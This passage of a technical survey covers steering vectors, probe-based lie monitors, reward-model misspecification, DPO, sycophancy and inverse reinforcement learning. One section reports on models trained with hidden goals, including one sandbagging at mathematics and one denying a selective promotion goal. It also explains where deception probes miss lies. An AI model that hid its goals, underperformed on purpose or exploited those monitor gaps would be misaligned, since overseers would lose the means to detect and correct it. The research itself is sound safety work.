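Researchers also use directions to change what a model does. They average the difference between its activations with and without some behaviour, then add this average, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested the method on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average, but it made the desired answer less likely in about a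 third of cases, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

One predictor of these failures was how well the individual differences agreed, which Braun measured by the cosine of the angle between each difference and their average. If every difference is (1, 0), the average is (1, 0) and every cosine is 1. If half are (1, 3) and half are (1, −3), the average is still (1, 0), but each cosine is only 0.32 and the steering vector matches none of the changes it is supposed to produce. In the extreme case of the circle of weekdays, the seven steps from one day to the next add up to zero, so a steering vector for "one day later" made by averaging them would do nothing.

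Braun also measured how well the steering direction separates activations with the behaviour from those without it. This separation is the distance between the two groups' averages along that direction, divided by the typical spread within each group. If the averages are 2 apart, a spread of 0.5 gives a separation of 4, and a spread of 2 gives a separation of 1. Both agreement and separation were higher in the datasets where steering worked reliably.

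Braun concludes that steering fails where a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit that explanation but don't prove it. A further experiment, which compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, gives it some support. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, but none was clearly better than the rest, and they tended to fail on the same datasets.

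When activations have more dimensions than there are examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. Separating the training data is therefore weak evidence of a usable direction. Braun's classifiers separated the two groups almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer, but they were tested on the same 1,000 activation vectors they were trained on, and each vector had 4,096 dimensions.

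A direction can also be hard to steer along because it lies close to another feature's direction. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds this pattern among features from a sparse autoencoder. In a model with 9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between this closeness and how well a feature could be steered was −0.49, so closeness is a useful warning but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

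The direction that reads a concept best may not be the one that changes it. In the earlier example, adding the "cat" probe (1, −4/3) to the activations raises the strength of "cat" by 2.8 but lowers that of "happy" by 2.2. Adding the storage direction (1, 0) raises "cat" by 1 and does not change "happy". The same problem may have occurred in Nyoma's experiment, where adding the deception direction to the activations behind honest answers produced incoherent text instead of lies in all eight trials, and subtracting it from lies never produced the truth.

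### When good predictions are enough

A developer may reply that a probe only has to predict well, whether or not the model represents the concept as a linear direction. This is largely right for Gemini's cyberattack probe, because experts can tell from the text whether a prompt asks for help with an attack. The developers can therefore label examples, test the probe on the kinds of traffic they expect, and correct it when it fails. They can also pass uncertain cases to a language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower measured error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error overlapped.

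A probe with a high AUROC can still fail as a monitor, because a monitor also needs a threshold that works on new data. At its default threshold, one linear probe in the Mistral study caught 99% of the lies in one dataset and none in another. The threshold matters even more when lies are rare. In one test, a probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues caught 94% of lies and flagged 3% of honest answers. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, it would flag about 31 of every thousand answers, and only about one of those would be a lie. That may be acceptable if flagged answers get a second check, but not if each flag leads to a penalty.

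The reply is weaker when nobody can label the cases that matter. If a model denies having a hidden goal, the text of the denial doesn't reveal whether it is true. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied this problem in models trained to have hidden goals. In one test, two models denied having the same goal in structurally identical conversations, but only one had it. A probe trained on FIBS distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, a score it could not have achieved by recognizing a template.

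Results for other models were less clear. The score was only 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Another model promoted a fictional company to business customers but not to free users. The probe caught its false denials to business customers, but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, in these conversations, neither model believed it had the goal. For the mathematics model, they support this with a second method of reading activations, and the probe's score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. If they are right, the probes correctly reported what the models represented at the time, but an auditor who wanted to know whether the models would pursue the goals elsewhere would still have got the wrong answer.

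Predicting well on tests is also not enough when a developer treats a low score as evidence that a model is honest. The model may tell lies unlike any in the tests, and good results on familiar data don't limit the errors on unfamiliar data unless there is some bound on how the two differ. The Mistral probe gave its lowest scores to lies about dangerous knowledge, which a safety monitor should catch. A developer who knew which features the probe relied on, and that the model used them when it lied, would have some reason to expect the probe to work in a new case.

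## What do preference models learn when people do not choose as the models assume?

Probes learn from labels that are right or wrong, while reward models learn from people's choices. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) for the logistic function, the Bradley-Terry chance that someone prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Developers collect comparisons from annotators (people hired to judge responses) and look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. This is the same as minimizing the loss

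−Σ ln σ(r(w) − r(l)),

where w is the response that the annotator chose in each comparison and l is the one they rejected. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two rewards are equal, 0.31 if the chosen response is ahead by 1, and 1.31 if it is behind by 1.

The formula puts every response on a single scale, which rules out circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Distances on the scale also add up, so if people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that they choose A over C 88% of the time. It also uses one set of rewards to describe everyone, and so assumes that it makes no difference which annotator judges which pair.

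### Cycles

Annotators can break these rules as a group even if each one is consistent. Suppose one third rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair, Bradley-Terry training gives every response the same reward and predicts a 50% split for each pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that a single person can also produce a cycle if different qualities decide different comparisons.

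Language models, which developers increasingly use as judges, produce cycles too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycles among three answers to the same question in 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgements, 12.2% of Llama-4's and 15.3% of Gemini-2.5's. Such rates do not refute the Bradley-Terry model on their own, since it allows for random choices. A judge who compares three equally good answers in pairs, tossing a coin each time, will produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

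A better test uses how often a judge makes each choice. If the judge chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, then the judge should choose A over C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. This property, strong stochastic transitivity, follows from any model in which each response has a fixed score and the judge adds independent random noise of the same kind to every score. Checking it therefore tests all such models, not just the logistic one.

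Chawla, Thompson and Young ran this test on seven open-weight language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). The models repeatedly compared 50 items in each of four tasks, which covered city populations, isotope half-lives, the funniness of jokes, and whom a runaway car should sacrifice. In the last task, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. For nearly every model and task, violations were larger than one noisy scale could explain. They remained when the researchers compared only answers to the same wording of the question with the items in the same order.

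Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model's choices come from a mixture of several consistent orderings. They fitted such a mixture, allowing for some random choices. For the car dilemmas, it contained the equivalent of 4.89 orderings for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.57 for human answers, which came from many different people. But it contained only one for Gemma 4 31B, whose choices also violated transitivity, so mixtures cannot be the whole explanation. The DeepSeek figure is also doubtful, because the method was reliable only up to four orderings in trials on artificial data.

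### Annotators who disagree

It is hard to work out from pairwise comparisons how annotators differ. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half ranks them B, A, C and the other half ranks them C, A, B. In both populations, every pair splits 50–50. If each annotator judges one pair, no amount of data can distinguish the two populations. Yet everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second, a difference that matters to a developer who wants an acceptable compromise.

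Raheja and Pochhi report a general result of this kind by Qin and colleagues. When annotators have different preferences, pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mix, and developers need rankings of three or more responses. In the example, developers could identify the mix by having each annotator rank all three responses, or by asking each annotator about all three pairs and recording which answers came from the same person.

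Chawla and colleagues could separate several orderings using pairwise data only because they assumed that each ordering follows the Bradley-Terry formula, apart from the random choices. They tested the method on artificial data generated from the same assumption, so the trials do not show that the method would find the right orderings if the assumption were false.

### The closest wrong model

Bradley-Terry training uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) shows that the estimates from such a model still approach a definite limit as the amount of data grows, but that limit may not be the quantity the researcher wanted to know, and the standard statistical tests are no longer valid.

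Lecture notes from Stanford explain what the limit is. Let g be the true distribution of the data and f the model's distribution for some setting of its parameters. Then

average of ln f = average of ln g − KL(g‖f),

where both averages are over data drawn from g. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood makes the left side as large as possible. The first term on the right does not depend on the parameters, so the method ends up with the model that has the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

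For preferences, that means the rewards that minimize

Σ n(i, j) · KL(p(i, j)‖q(i, j)),

where n(i, j) is the number of comparisons between responses i and j, p(i, j) is how often people really choose i, and q(i, j) is how often the fitted model predicts that they will. If some set of rewards matches people's choices exactly, every term can be zero, and the numbers of comparisons do not affect the answer. If no set of rewards does, an error on a common comparison costs more than the same error on a rare one. The closest model then depends on which comparisons the developers happened to collect.

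In the example with three groups of annotators, the response that ranks first depends on which pair developers leave out. If they never compare A with C, training scores A above B by ln 2, or 0.69, and B above C by the same amount. The trained model then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. If developers instead leave out the comparison of A with B, B ranks first, and if they leave out B with C, C ranks first.

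More data of the same kind would not reveal the problem. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject in *The Bactra Review*, notes that estimates often follow the usual bell curve even when the model is badly wrong. Narrow error bars therefore show that an estimate is close to the value it would approach with unlimited data, but that value may still be far from the truth.

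*Mind the Gap* (2026) proves guarantees for preference learning that hold even when the Bradley-Terry model is false, because they include a term for what the model cannot fit. The term is the lowest average loss that any one reward function can reach, minus the average of the lowest losses reachable on each comparison separately. It is zero if people follow the Bradley-Terry model and some setting of the reward model's parameters represents the true reward exactly. For the three groups, with equal numbers of comparisons, the two losses are 0.6931 and 0.6365, so the term is 0.0566. Although the term is numerically small, the fitted rewards contain no information about what anyone prefers.

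The formula holds without any assumption about how people choose when winners and losers are drawn independently from two distributions, a case considered in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). The reward for a response is then the logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. A response that is three times as common among winners gets a reward of ln 3, or about 1.1. Winners and losers would be drawn this way if a developer paired answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one and always labelled the strong model's answer as better. But the reward would measure how much more typical an answer is of the strong model than of the weak one, which may differ from how good the answer is.

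### A second assumption in DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model first and then a policy, with a KL penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting policy π₀. If the policy could be any probability distribution at all, the best one would give each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this formula in reverse to avoid training a separate reward model. Solving for the reward gives β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels. Developers can then train the policy π directly on the comparisons, with the loss

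−Σ ln σ(β ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π₀(l))).

This derivation requires a policy that can represent every distribution over responses. A language model cannot do that, because it has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proved that DPO then finds the closest reward function that the policy can express. As in White's result, closeness is measured by KL divergence, weighted by the number of comparisons for each pair of responses.

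Their example shows how bad the result can be. Outputs 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the outputs probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. The policy can make output 2 more likely than output 3 only by making output 1 less likely than output 3.

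Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between outputs 1 and 3. Their true rewards differ by 1, and DPO's implied rewards for them differ by βθ, so θ ends up at about 1/β. A positive θ lowers the probability of output 2, which is the best one. These are the results when β is 10:

| Method and comparisons | θ | Output 1 | Output 2 (best) | Output 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
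| Starting policy | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1 |
| DPO, nearly all between 1 and 3 | 0.1 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 0.968 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.043 | 31.9% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 1.014 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 1.018 |

In the second row, training has made the best output the least likely and left the policy worse than before, even with unlimited data, perfect optimization and annotators who fit the formula. The imbalance does not need to be extreme. If the other two pairs are equally common, θ becomes positive once comparisons between outputs 1 and 3 make up about 65% of the total.

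Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the training data. It allows only adjustments that would not change the policy RLHF chooses, at least for small changes to the policy. In the example, small changes to θ trade output 1 against output 2, so only the difference between their rewards matters, and AuxDPO allows any adjustment that is the same for both. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can represent, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the adjustments account for. This gives θ = −0.05 for any mix of comparisons, close to RLHF's −0.053. The general proof covers policies that stay close to the starting one, which requires a large enough β.

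In experiments on three small language models, training with AuxDPO led to higher accuracy than training with DPO in all twelve comparisons. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25.4% of the exam questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark correctly. After training on a general set of preferences, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training used questions from the benchmark itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. On a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, general training with DPO made the smallest model 8% less accurate, while AuxDPO made it 18% more accurate.

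One would expect these gains if the policy's limits were holding DPO back, but the gains do not prove it. AuxDPO adds two adjustable numbers for every training comparison, which could help in other ways, such as by absorbing noise in the labels. The experiments also compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two DPO variants, not with RLHF, whose result AuxDPO is supposed to reproduce.

### A learned preference with the wrong sign

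A reward model may misrepresent what annotators prefer even if it can give any score to any response. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In the example, a user states a false belief, and the starting policy has four possible responses. Responses a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the mistake. The table shows how likely the policy is to give each response and how often people choose the agreeing response over the correcting one.

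| | c, corrects (30%) | d, corrects (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| a, agrees (10%) | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| b, agrees (50%) | 35.6% | 98.0% |

People also choose b over a 50.9% of the time and d over c 94.4% of the time. The choices contain a cycle, since people usually choose b over d, d over c, and c over b.

Shapira and colleagues measure annotators' bias towards agreement by converting each percentage in the table to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the difference in reward that would produce that percentage under the Bradley-Terry model. They then average the log-odds, giving more weight to pairs that the policy is more likely to produce, and get +0.316, which favours agreement. But when they fit Bradley-Terry rewards to all the comparisons, the agreeing responses score 0.066 lower on average than the correcting ones.

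The fitted reward discourages sycophancy here, and so looks like an improvement, only because a and b happen to be the agreeing responses and c and d the corrections. If they were swapped and the numbers stayed the same, the annotators would favour correction and the fitted reward would favour agreement.

It is also debatable which of the two numbers is wrong. The agreeing responses win only 48.4% of their comparisons with the correcting ones. The average log-odds is positive because the 98% contributes log-odds of 3.9. Bradley-Terry training with unrestricted rewards always reproduces each response's overall share of wins, so the fitted model also gives the agreeing responses 48.4%. If people followed the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds would equal the difference in average reward. Here the two differ in sign, so "what annotators prefer on average" has no single meaning.

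Shapira and colleagues also proved a stability bound. Let ε be the average difference between the real and fitted choice rates for pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, and suppose that all these rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

difference in average reward ≥ bias in log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

If δ is 0.1 and the bias is 0.316, the reward must favour agreement as long as ε is below 0.028. But for the four responses, ε is 0.17 and δ is 0.02, so the bound guarantees only that the difference is above −8.5, which does not establish that the reward favours agreement. The bound is weak when choices are very one-sided, because near 0% or 100% a small change in the rate produces a large change in log-odds.

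Real reward models often favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues collected a large set of prompts that each contained a user's mistake. For each prompt, they had language models write 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Style may explain some of that difference, because the instructions for writing agreeing responses also encouraged a more supportive tone.

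### Does any departure cause a jump in the data needed?

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that even the smallest departure from the Bradley-Terry model causes a sudden jump in the number of comparisons needed to rank n responses. Let Δ be the smallest difference in reward between any two responses, and let γ be the largest difference between a real choice rate and the rate predicted by the best-fitting rewards. According to Guo, the number of comparisons is proportional to n ln n/Δ² when γ is zero, and at least proportional to n²/γ² when γ is above zero. If this were right, no stability bound could cover the amount of data needed, because an arbitrarily small violation would have a large effect.

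The claim about "any" departure conflicts with the thesis's own appendix, where Guo places the boundary at γ = Δ/n and states that the ordinary requirement still holds below it. For 500 responses and Δ = 0.008, the boundary is 0.000016, and smaller departures need no extra data. The boundary approaches zero only as the number of responses grows without limit, and Guo acknowledges elsewhere that the claim of a jump is about this limit.

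The proofs do not establish a jump above the boundary either. The appendix proof shows that at least ln n/(4γ²) comparisons are necessary, but then treats this bound as n²/γ². For 500 responses and a γ of 0.08, these expressions equal 243 and 39 million. The main text sketches a different proof, but its steps together imply that the required number of comparisons is proportional to n²γ²/Δ², which shrinks smoothly to zero as γ does.

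In Guo's simulations with 100 responses, the number of comparisons needed rose from 1,847 when γ was zero to 15,329 when it was 0.01. Two points cannot show whether this increase is a jump or a steep slope, and Guo acknowledges in a caption that such measurements cannot test the discontinuity. Guo also uses how often real annotators disagree to estimate their γ at roughly 0.06 to 0.14. But annotators can disagree without departing from the model, which predicts that people will split evenly over two equally good responses.

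A weaker version of the claim is reasonable. The Bradley-Terry model needs less data because comparing A with B and B with C also provides information about A and C. Anyone who can't rely on a connection between pairs has to compare every pair directly, and 500 responses make 124,750 pairs.

Guo also argues that RLHF tolerates misspecification better than DPO, with a loss proportional to γ² instead of γ. The argument assumes that the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true reward almost exactly. But White's result implies that training will find the reward that best fits people's choices, even if a more accurate one is available. RLHF did score higher in the thesis's simulations, but Guo's argument does not explain why.

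### When a correct ranking is enough

Some uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks responses. In best-of-N sampling, for instance, a developer generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it does not matter how far apart the rewards are.

For such uses, training can succeed even if the logistic formula is wrong. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their share of wins. If people's choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, this ranking never puts a response below one that it usually beats. Strong stochastic transitivity is a much weaker assumption than the logistic formula, but the language models in the study by Chawla and colleagues violated it.

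Ranking responses in the right order also depends on comparing every pair equally often. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time; A over C, B over C, and C over D 70% of the time; and A over D and B over D 90% of the time. These choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, with A first. But if developers compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D, training scores A 1.69 above D and B 2.20 above D, so it ranks B above A. Language models can generate endless responses, so developers can compare only a small and uneven selection of pairs.

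When developers use the reward to train a policy, the size of the differences in reward matters as well as the ranking. In the earlier example of inattentive annotators, who choose at random 2% of the time, training ranks the two responses correctly but estimates a true difference in reward of 8 as only 4.56. Suppose the two responses start out equally likely and β is 1. A policy trained on the true rewards would give the worse response 0.03% of the time, while one trained on the estimated rewards would give it about 1% of the time, roughly 30 times as often. That increase could matter greatly if the worse response is dangerous.

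When majorities form a cycle, there is no correct ranking for a reward model to learn. The three groups of annotators do not agree on a best response, so which response the model scores highest depends on the mix of comparisons it was trained on.

### Methods without a reward scale

Some methods give up the single scale and model choices between pairs directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a general preference model that represents each response by a list of numbers instead of one reward. The model computes a score for each pair from their two lists, and swapping the responses reverses the score's sign. In a simple version, each response is a point on a circle around the origin, and the score for a pair is the square of the radius times the sine of the angle from the first point to the second. Three evenly spaced points form a cycle in which each response beats the next.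 With a radius of 0.89, each response's score against the next is 0.69, which the logistic function converts to a 67% chance of being chosen. This model fits the three groups of annotators, which no set of rewards can do.

Without a reward, developers need a different goal for training the policy. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats alignment as a game between two policies. Each produces a response, and the one whose response people prefer wins. Raheja and Pochhi define the goal as a policy that wins at least as often as it loses against every other policy. For the three groups, that policy gives each response a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose two thirds of its games to one that always gave C.

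Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many responses, even if preferences contain cycles, and in that sense the method assumes much less than RLHF does. It still has to learn the choice rates from a limited number of comparisons and represent the winning policy with a real network. It also uses only the average choice rate for each pair, so it cannot distinguish the two populations whose pairs all split 50–50. Winning a majority of comparisons also does not show how bad the losing responses are for the people who dislike them.

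Another limit is that the calculation of the winning policy uses only people's choices, not whether the responses are true. In the example of the four responses to a mistaken user, if nothing keeps the policy close to its starting point, the winning policy gives b 42% of the time, c 45% and d 13%. It agrees with the false belief less often than the starting policy, which did so 60% of the time. But if c and d were the responses that agreed with the user, and people's choices stayed the same, the same policy would agree with the false belief 58% of the time.

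## How wrong can a model of human behaviour be before the inferred reward is wrong?

Preference models learn from choices between responses, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's reward from how they act in an environment. The environment consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the dynamics, which are the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. A reward that arrives t steps later counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1.

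Developers who use IRL only to copy a skill can accept any reward that reproduces the skill well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mainly concerns the use of IRL to find out what people want, which requires the reward itself to be right.

### Three models of behaviour

IRL needs a behavioural model, which is a rule that turns a reward into a policy. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward a person can expect if they take action a in state s and choose perfectly from then on. The *optimal* model assumes that people always take an action with the highest Q. The *Boltzmann-rational* model assumes that they take each action with a probability proportional to

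e^(β·Q(s, a)),

where a higher β, usually called the temperature parameter, means fewer mistakes. With two actions and a β of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to Q.

The *maximum causal entropy* model assumes that people maximize their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. Skalse and Abate suggest that this captures some of the caution of people who know they make mistakes. For example, a traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing one connection would ruin the trip.

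All three models are much simpler than people are. An algorithm can't avoid this problem by inferring the behavioural model along with the reward, because many combinations of model and reward fit the same behaviour. For example, someone who always makes the best choice for a reward R acts exactly like someone who always makes the worst choice for −R. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations does not resolve this ambiguity in general.

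### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even a correct behavioural model leaves the reward ambiguous. Suppose a walker can go straight to a shop, for a reward of 1, or go through a park, for a reward of u on entering and v on leaving. If γ is 0.95, the park route is worth u + 0.95v. This is 0 if u and v are both 0, but also if u is 190 and v is −200. In either case, a Boltzmann-rational walker with a β of 1 goes straight to the shop 73% of the time.

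These two rewards differ by *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Φ can assign any number to each state, and in the example it is 200 for the park and 0 elsewhere. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the general theorem that, under the maximum causal entropy model, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the dynamics and the discount rate stay the same, because shaping does not change how the reward ranks policies.

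### A bound on the average error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in the behavioural model always leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, which the algorithm fits by maximum likelihood under the assumed model.

The first result is negative and applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of observed actions and any ε above zero, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is within a KL divergence of ε from the model, in every state and for every reward. Each observed action is the one this person was most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters θ is more than half of the largest possible.

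In this construction, the person is strongly attracted to angles within extremely narrow ranges around those in the data. The ranges are so narrow that the person would still hardly ever choose an angle inside them, which means the failure depends on data that would almost never occur. Hong and colleagues therefore also studied the average error over all the data a person might produce.

For this they assume *strong log-concavity*. It requires a number c above zero such that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere and in every direction. If θ* is the true reward and θ̂ the inferred one, then

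average of |θ̂ − θ*|² ≤ (2/c) · average KL(real behaviour‖assumed behaviour).

The stability bound uses the KL divergence, which compares how the person chooses with how the model predicts someone with the reward θ* would choose, averaged over the states the person visits.

The bound is easiest to derive with unlimited data. White's result implies that θ̂ is then the reward whose predicted behaviour has the smallest KL divergence from the real behaviour. Moving from θ̂ to θ* increases that divergence by at least (c/2)|θ̂ − θ*|² because of the curvature. The divergence at θ̂ is at least zero, so the increase is at most the divergence at θ*. Rearranging gives the bound. Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity for both the real behaviour and the assumed model, but this argument requires it only for the model, which a developer can examine.

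Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options whose rewards differ by θ, and the developer knows that θ is between −3 and 3. Under the Boltzmann model with a β of 1, c is 0.045, so 2/c is 44. If θ* is 2 and the person chooses at random 2% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.00027. The bound then limits the error in θ to 0.11, and the actual error is 0.07. If the developer instead allows θ to be anywhere between −8 and 8, c falls to 0.00034 and the bound rises to 1.3, because the model predicts almost the same choices when θ is 7 as when it is 8.

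Strong log-concavity roughly means that an action which loses its appeal as a parameter increases does not regain it at higher values. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem that breaks this rule, where moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. The walker also breaks the condition, because raising u by 0.95 and lowering v by 1 changes none of the predicted choices, so the curvature in that direction is zero and no positive c exists. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that only one reward fits the data best.

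They also bound the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount rate, by

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, this equals 167. A divergence that large would mean people's actions were typically e¹⁶⁷ times as likely as the model predicted, so the formula gives no useful guarantee when people plan far ahead.

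### Simulated and human demonstrations

In experiments, the error grew much more gradually than that formula suggests. Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing three small grids towards a goal of unknown value, with lava to avoid and a less valuable stopping point on the way. Some of the simulated people underestimated the 30% chance that a move would go in the wrong direction, and others discounted the future too heavily. As these biases grew, the error in the inferred value increased gradually, and less than proportionally to the KL divergence.

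Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. They also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the real human behaviour. For the assumed model, they mixed this policy with a nearly optimal one. The inferred position became more accurate as the share of the human policy in the mixture increased.

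These results are encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, so the algorithm could not confuse one reward with a shaped version of it. The mixtures in the human experiment also corrected every human error at the same rate. A developer who improves a behavioural model in practice will correct some mistakes before others, and correcting only some of them can make the result worse, as in the theory of the second best.

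### Comparing rewards by what they recommend

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in the inferred reward by the STARC distance instead of the ordinary distance between rewards. The ordinary distance can be large between rewards that rank policies the same way, such as R and 1,000R, and very small between rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders, such as 0.001R and −0.001R.

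To compute the STARC distance between two rewards, one replaces each with the smallest reward that differs from it only by changes that never affect a policy's value relative to others. These changes are potential shaping and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. One then rescales both results to length 1 and halves the distance between them. The STARC distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Rewards at right angles after rescaling are 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

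The STARC distance also gives an upper bound on the harm from using the wrong reward. Suppose a developer replaces one policy with another that the inferred reward rates at least as highly. The loss in true reward, as a fraction of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. When the distance is large, some replacement of this kind causes a large loss.

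Skalse and Abate then define robustness. Let f be the assumed behavioural model and g the way people really behave. The model f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if these conditions hold:

- Whenever f with one reward and g with another produce the same behaviour, the two rewards are at most ε apart.
- Whenever f produces the same behaviour from two rewards, they are at most ε apart.
- Every behaviour that g can produce is one that f can produce.
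- f and g are not the same.

The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are provably ε-robust exactly when, for every reward a person might have, the person behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of it. A model that assumes optimal behaviour cannot be ε-robust to anything when ε is small, except in trivial environments, because rewards that rank policies differently can share the same best policy.

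### People who are nearly indifferent

Skalse and Abate prove that, for any ε below 1, nearly correct predictions never guarantee that a continuous behavioural model is robust, if the allowed rewards include every reward of some fixed size. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward changes behaviour only slightly. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous.

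Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with a β of 1 chooses between two options whose rewards differ by 0.01. They choose the better option 50.25% of the time. If the two rewards were swapped, they would choose that same option 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point in the predicted choices can reverse the inferred preference. Requiring all rewards to be large does not help, because shaping can make a reward large without changing behaviour.

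The harm from the reversal depends on why the person chooses almost at random. If they hardly care, the reversal leaves them only 0.01 worse off. But their choices would look the same if they were confused and a great deal were at stake, and then the reversal could do serious harm.

The inferred reward is robust under a different restriction, which requires the allowed rewards to have both a minimum and a maximum size after all shaping has been removed. Under the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, rewards that rank policies differently always produce different behaviour. Within these limits, the difference in behaviour cannot become arbitrarily small unless the difference between the rewards does too. So for any allowed error ε in the inferred reward, the model can tolerate some error in predicted behaviour. For example, if two options differ in reward by at least 1, these models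 predict that the better one is chosen at least 73% of the time, so the prediction has to be wrong by at least 23 percentage points before the inferred preference reverses.

### A discount rate that is wrong by 0.01

Errors in the discount rate are harder to tolerate. Skalse and Abate prove that if an algorithm assumes one rate and people use another, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however close the two rates are. This holds for all three standard models of behaviour and every environment in which actions make a difference, provided that no reward function is ruled out in advance.

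Suppose the walker gets nothing from the park, gets 1 from the direct route, and discounts at 0.94, while the algorithm assumes 0.95. At the assumed rate, rewards of 190 for entering the park and −200 for leaving it are perfectly consistent with the walker's choices, since 190 − 0.95 · 200 is 0. But at the walker's actual rate, these rewards make the park route worth 190 − 0.94 · 200, which is 2. An assistant that used the inferred reward with the correct discount rate would send the walker through the park, even though they prefer the direct route. The true and inferred rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1. If the error in the discount rate were half as large, rewards of 380 and −400 would produce the same result.

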